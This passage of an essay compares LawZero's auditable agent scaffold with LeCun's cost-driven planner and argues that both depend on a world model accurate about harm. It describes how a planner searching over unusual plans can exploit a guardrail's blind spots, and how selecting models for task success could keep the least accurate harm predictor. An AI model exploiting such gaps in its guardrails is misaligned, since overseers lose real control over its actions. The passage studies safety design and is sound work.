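In its plan for agents, LawZero accepts much of LeCun's position. Under the 2026 design, the scaffold may choose actions by their predicted consequences, as long as it follows explicit criteria that people can audit. LeCun's planner also chooses actions by their predicted consequences, with costs as its explicit criteria. In both designs, a learned model makes predictions and something outside that model chooses among them. Once LawZero builds such a scaffold, it will face the problems of a planner, including the optimizer's curse and the need for a definition of harm that holds up under search, neither of which its theorem covers.

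LeCun's design depends just as much on the kind of world model Bengio is trying to build. A guardrail objective can penalize only the harm that the world model predicts, so that model must be accurate about harm in particular, including for the unusual plans that a planner tends to pick.

To combine the two designs, developers would have to connect LeCun's planner to Bengio's predictor and also follow LawZero's ban on choosing between versions of a model by their results in use. A robotics company would find this rule hard to accept, because the obvious way to choose a world model is to see which one helps the robot finish the most tasks.

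*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* gives a practical reason to take the rule seriously. Its planner did best on distant goals when it used the least accurate version of its world model. A developer who selected for success on those goals would have kept that version, and a guardrail objective would then have had to rely on the less accurate model's predictions of harm.
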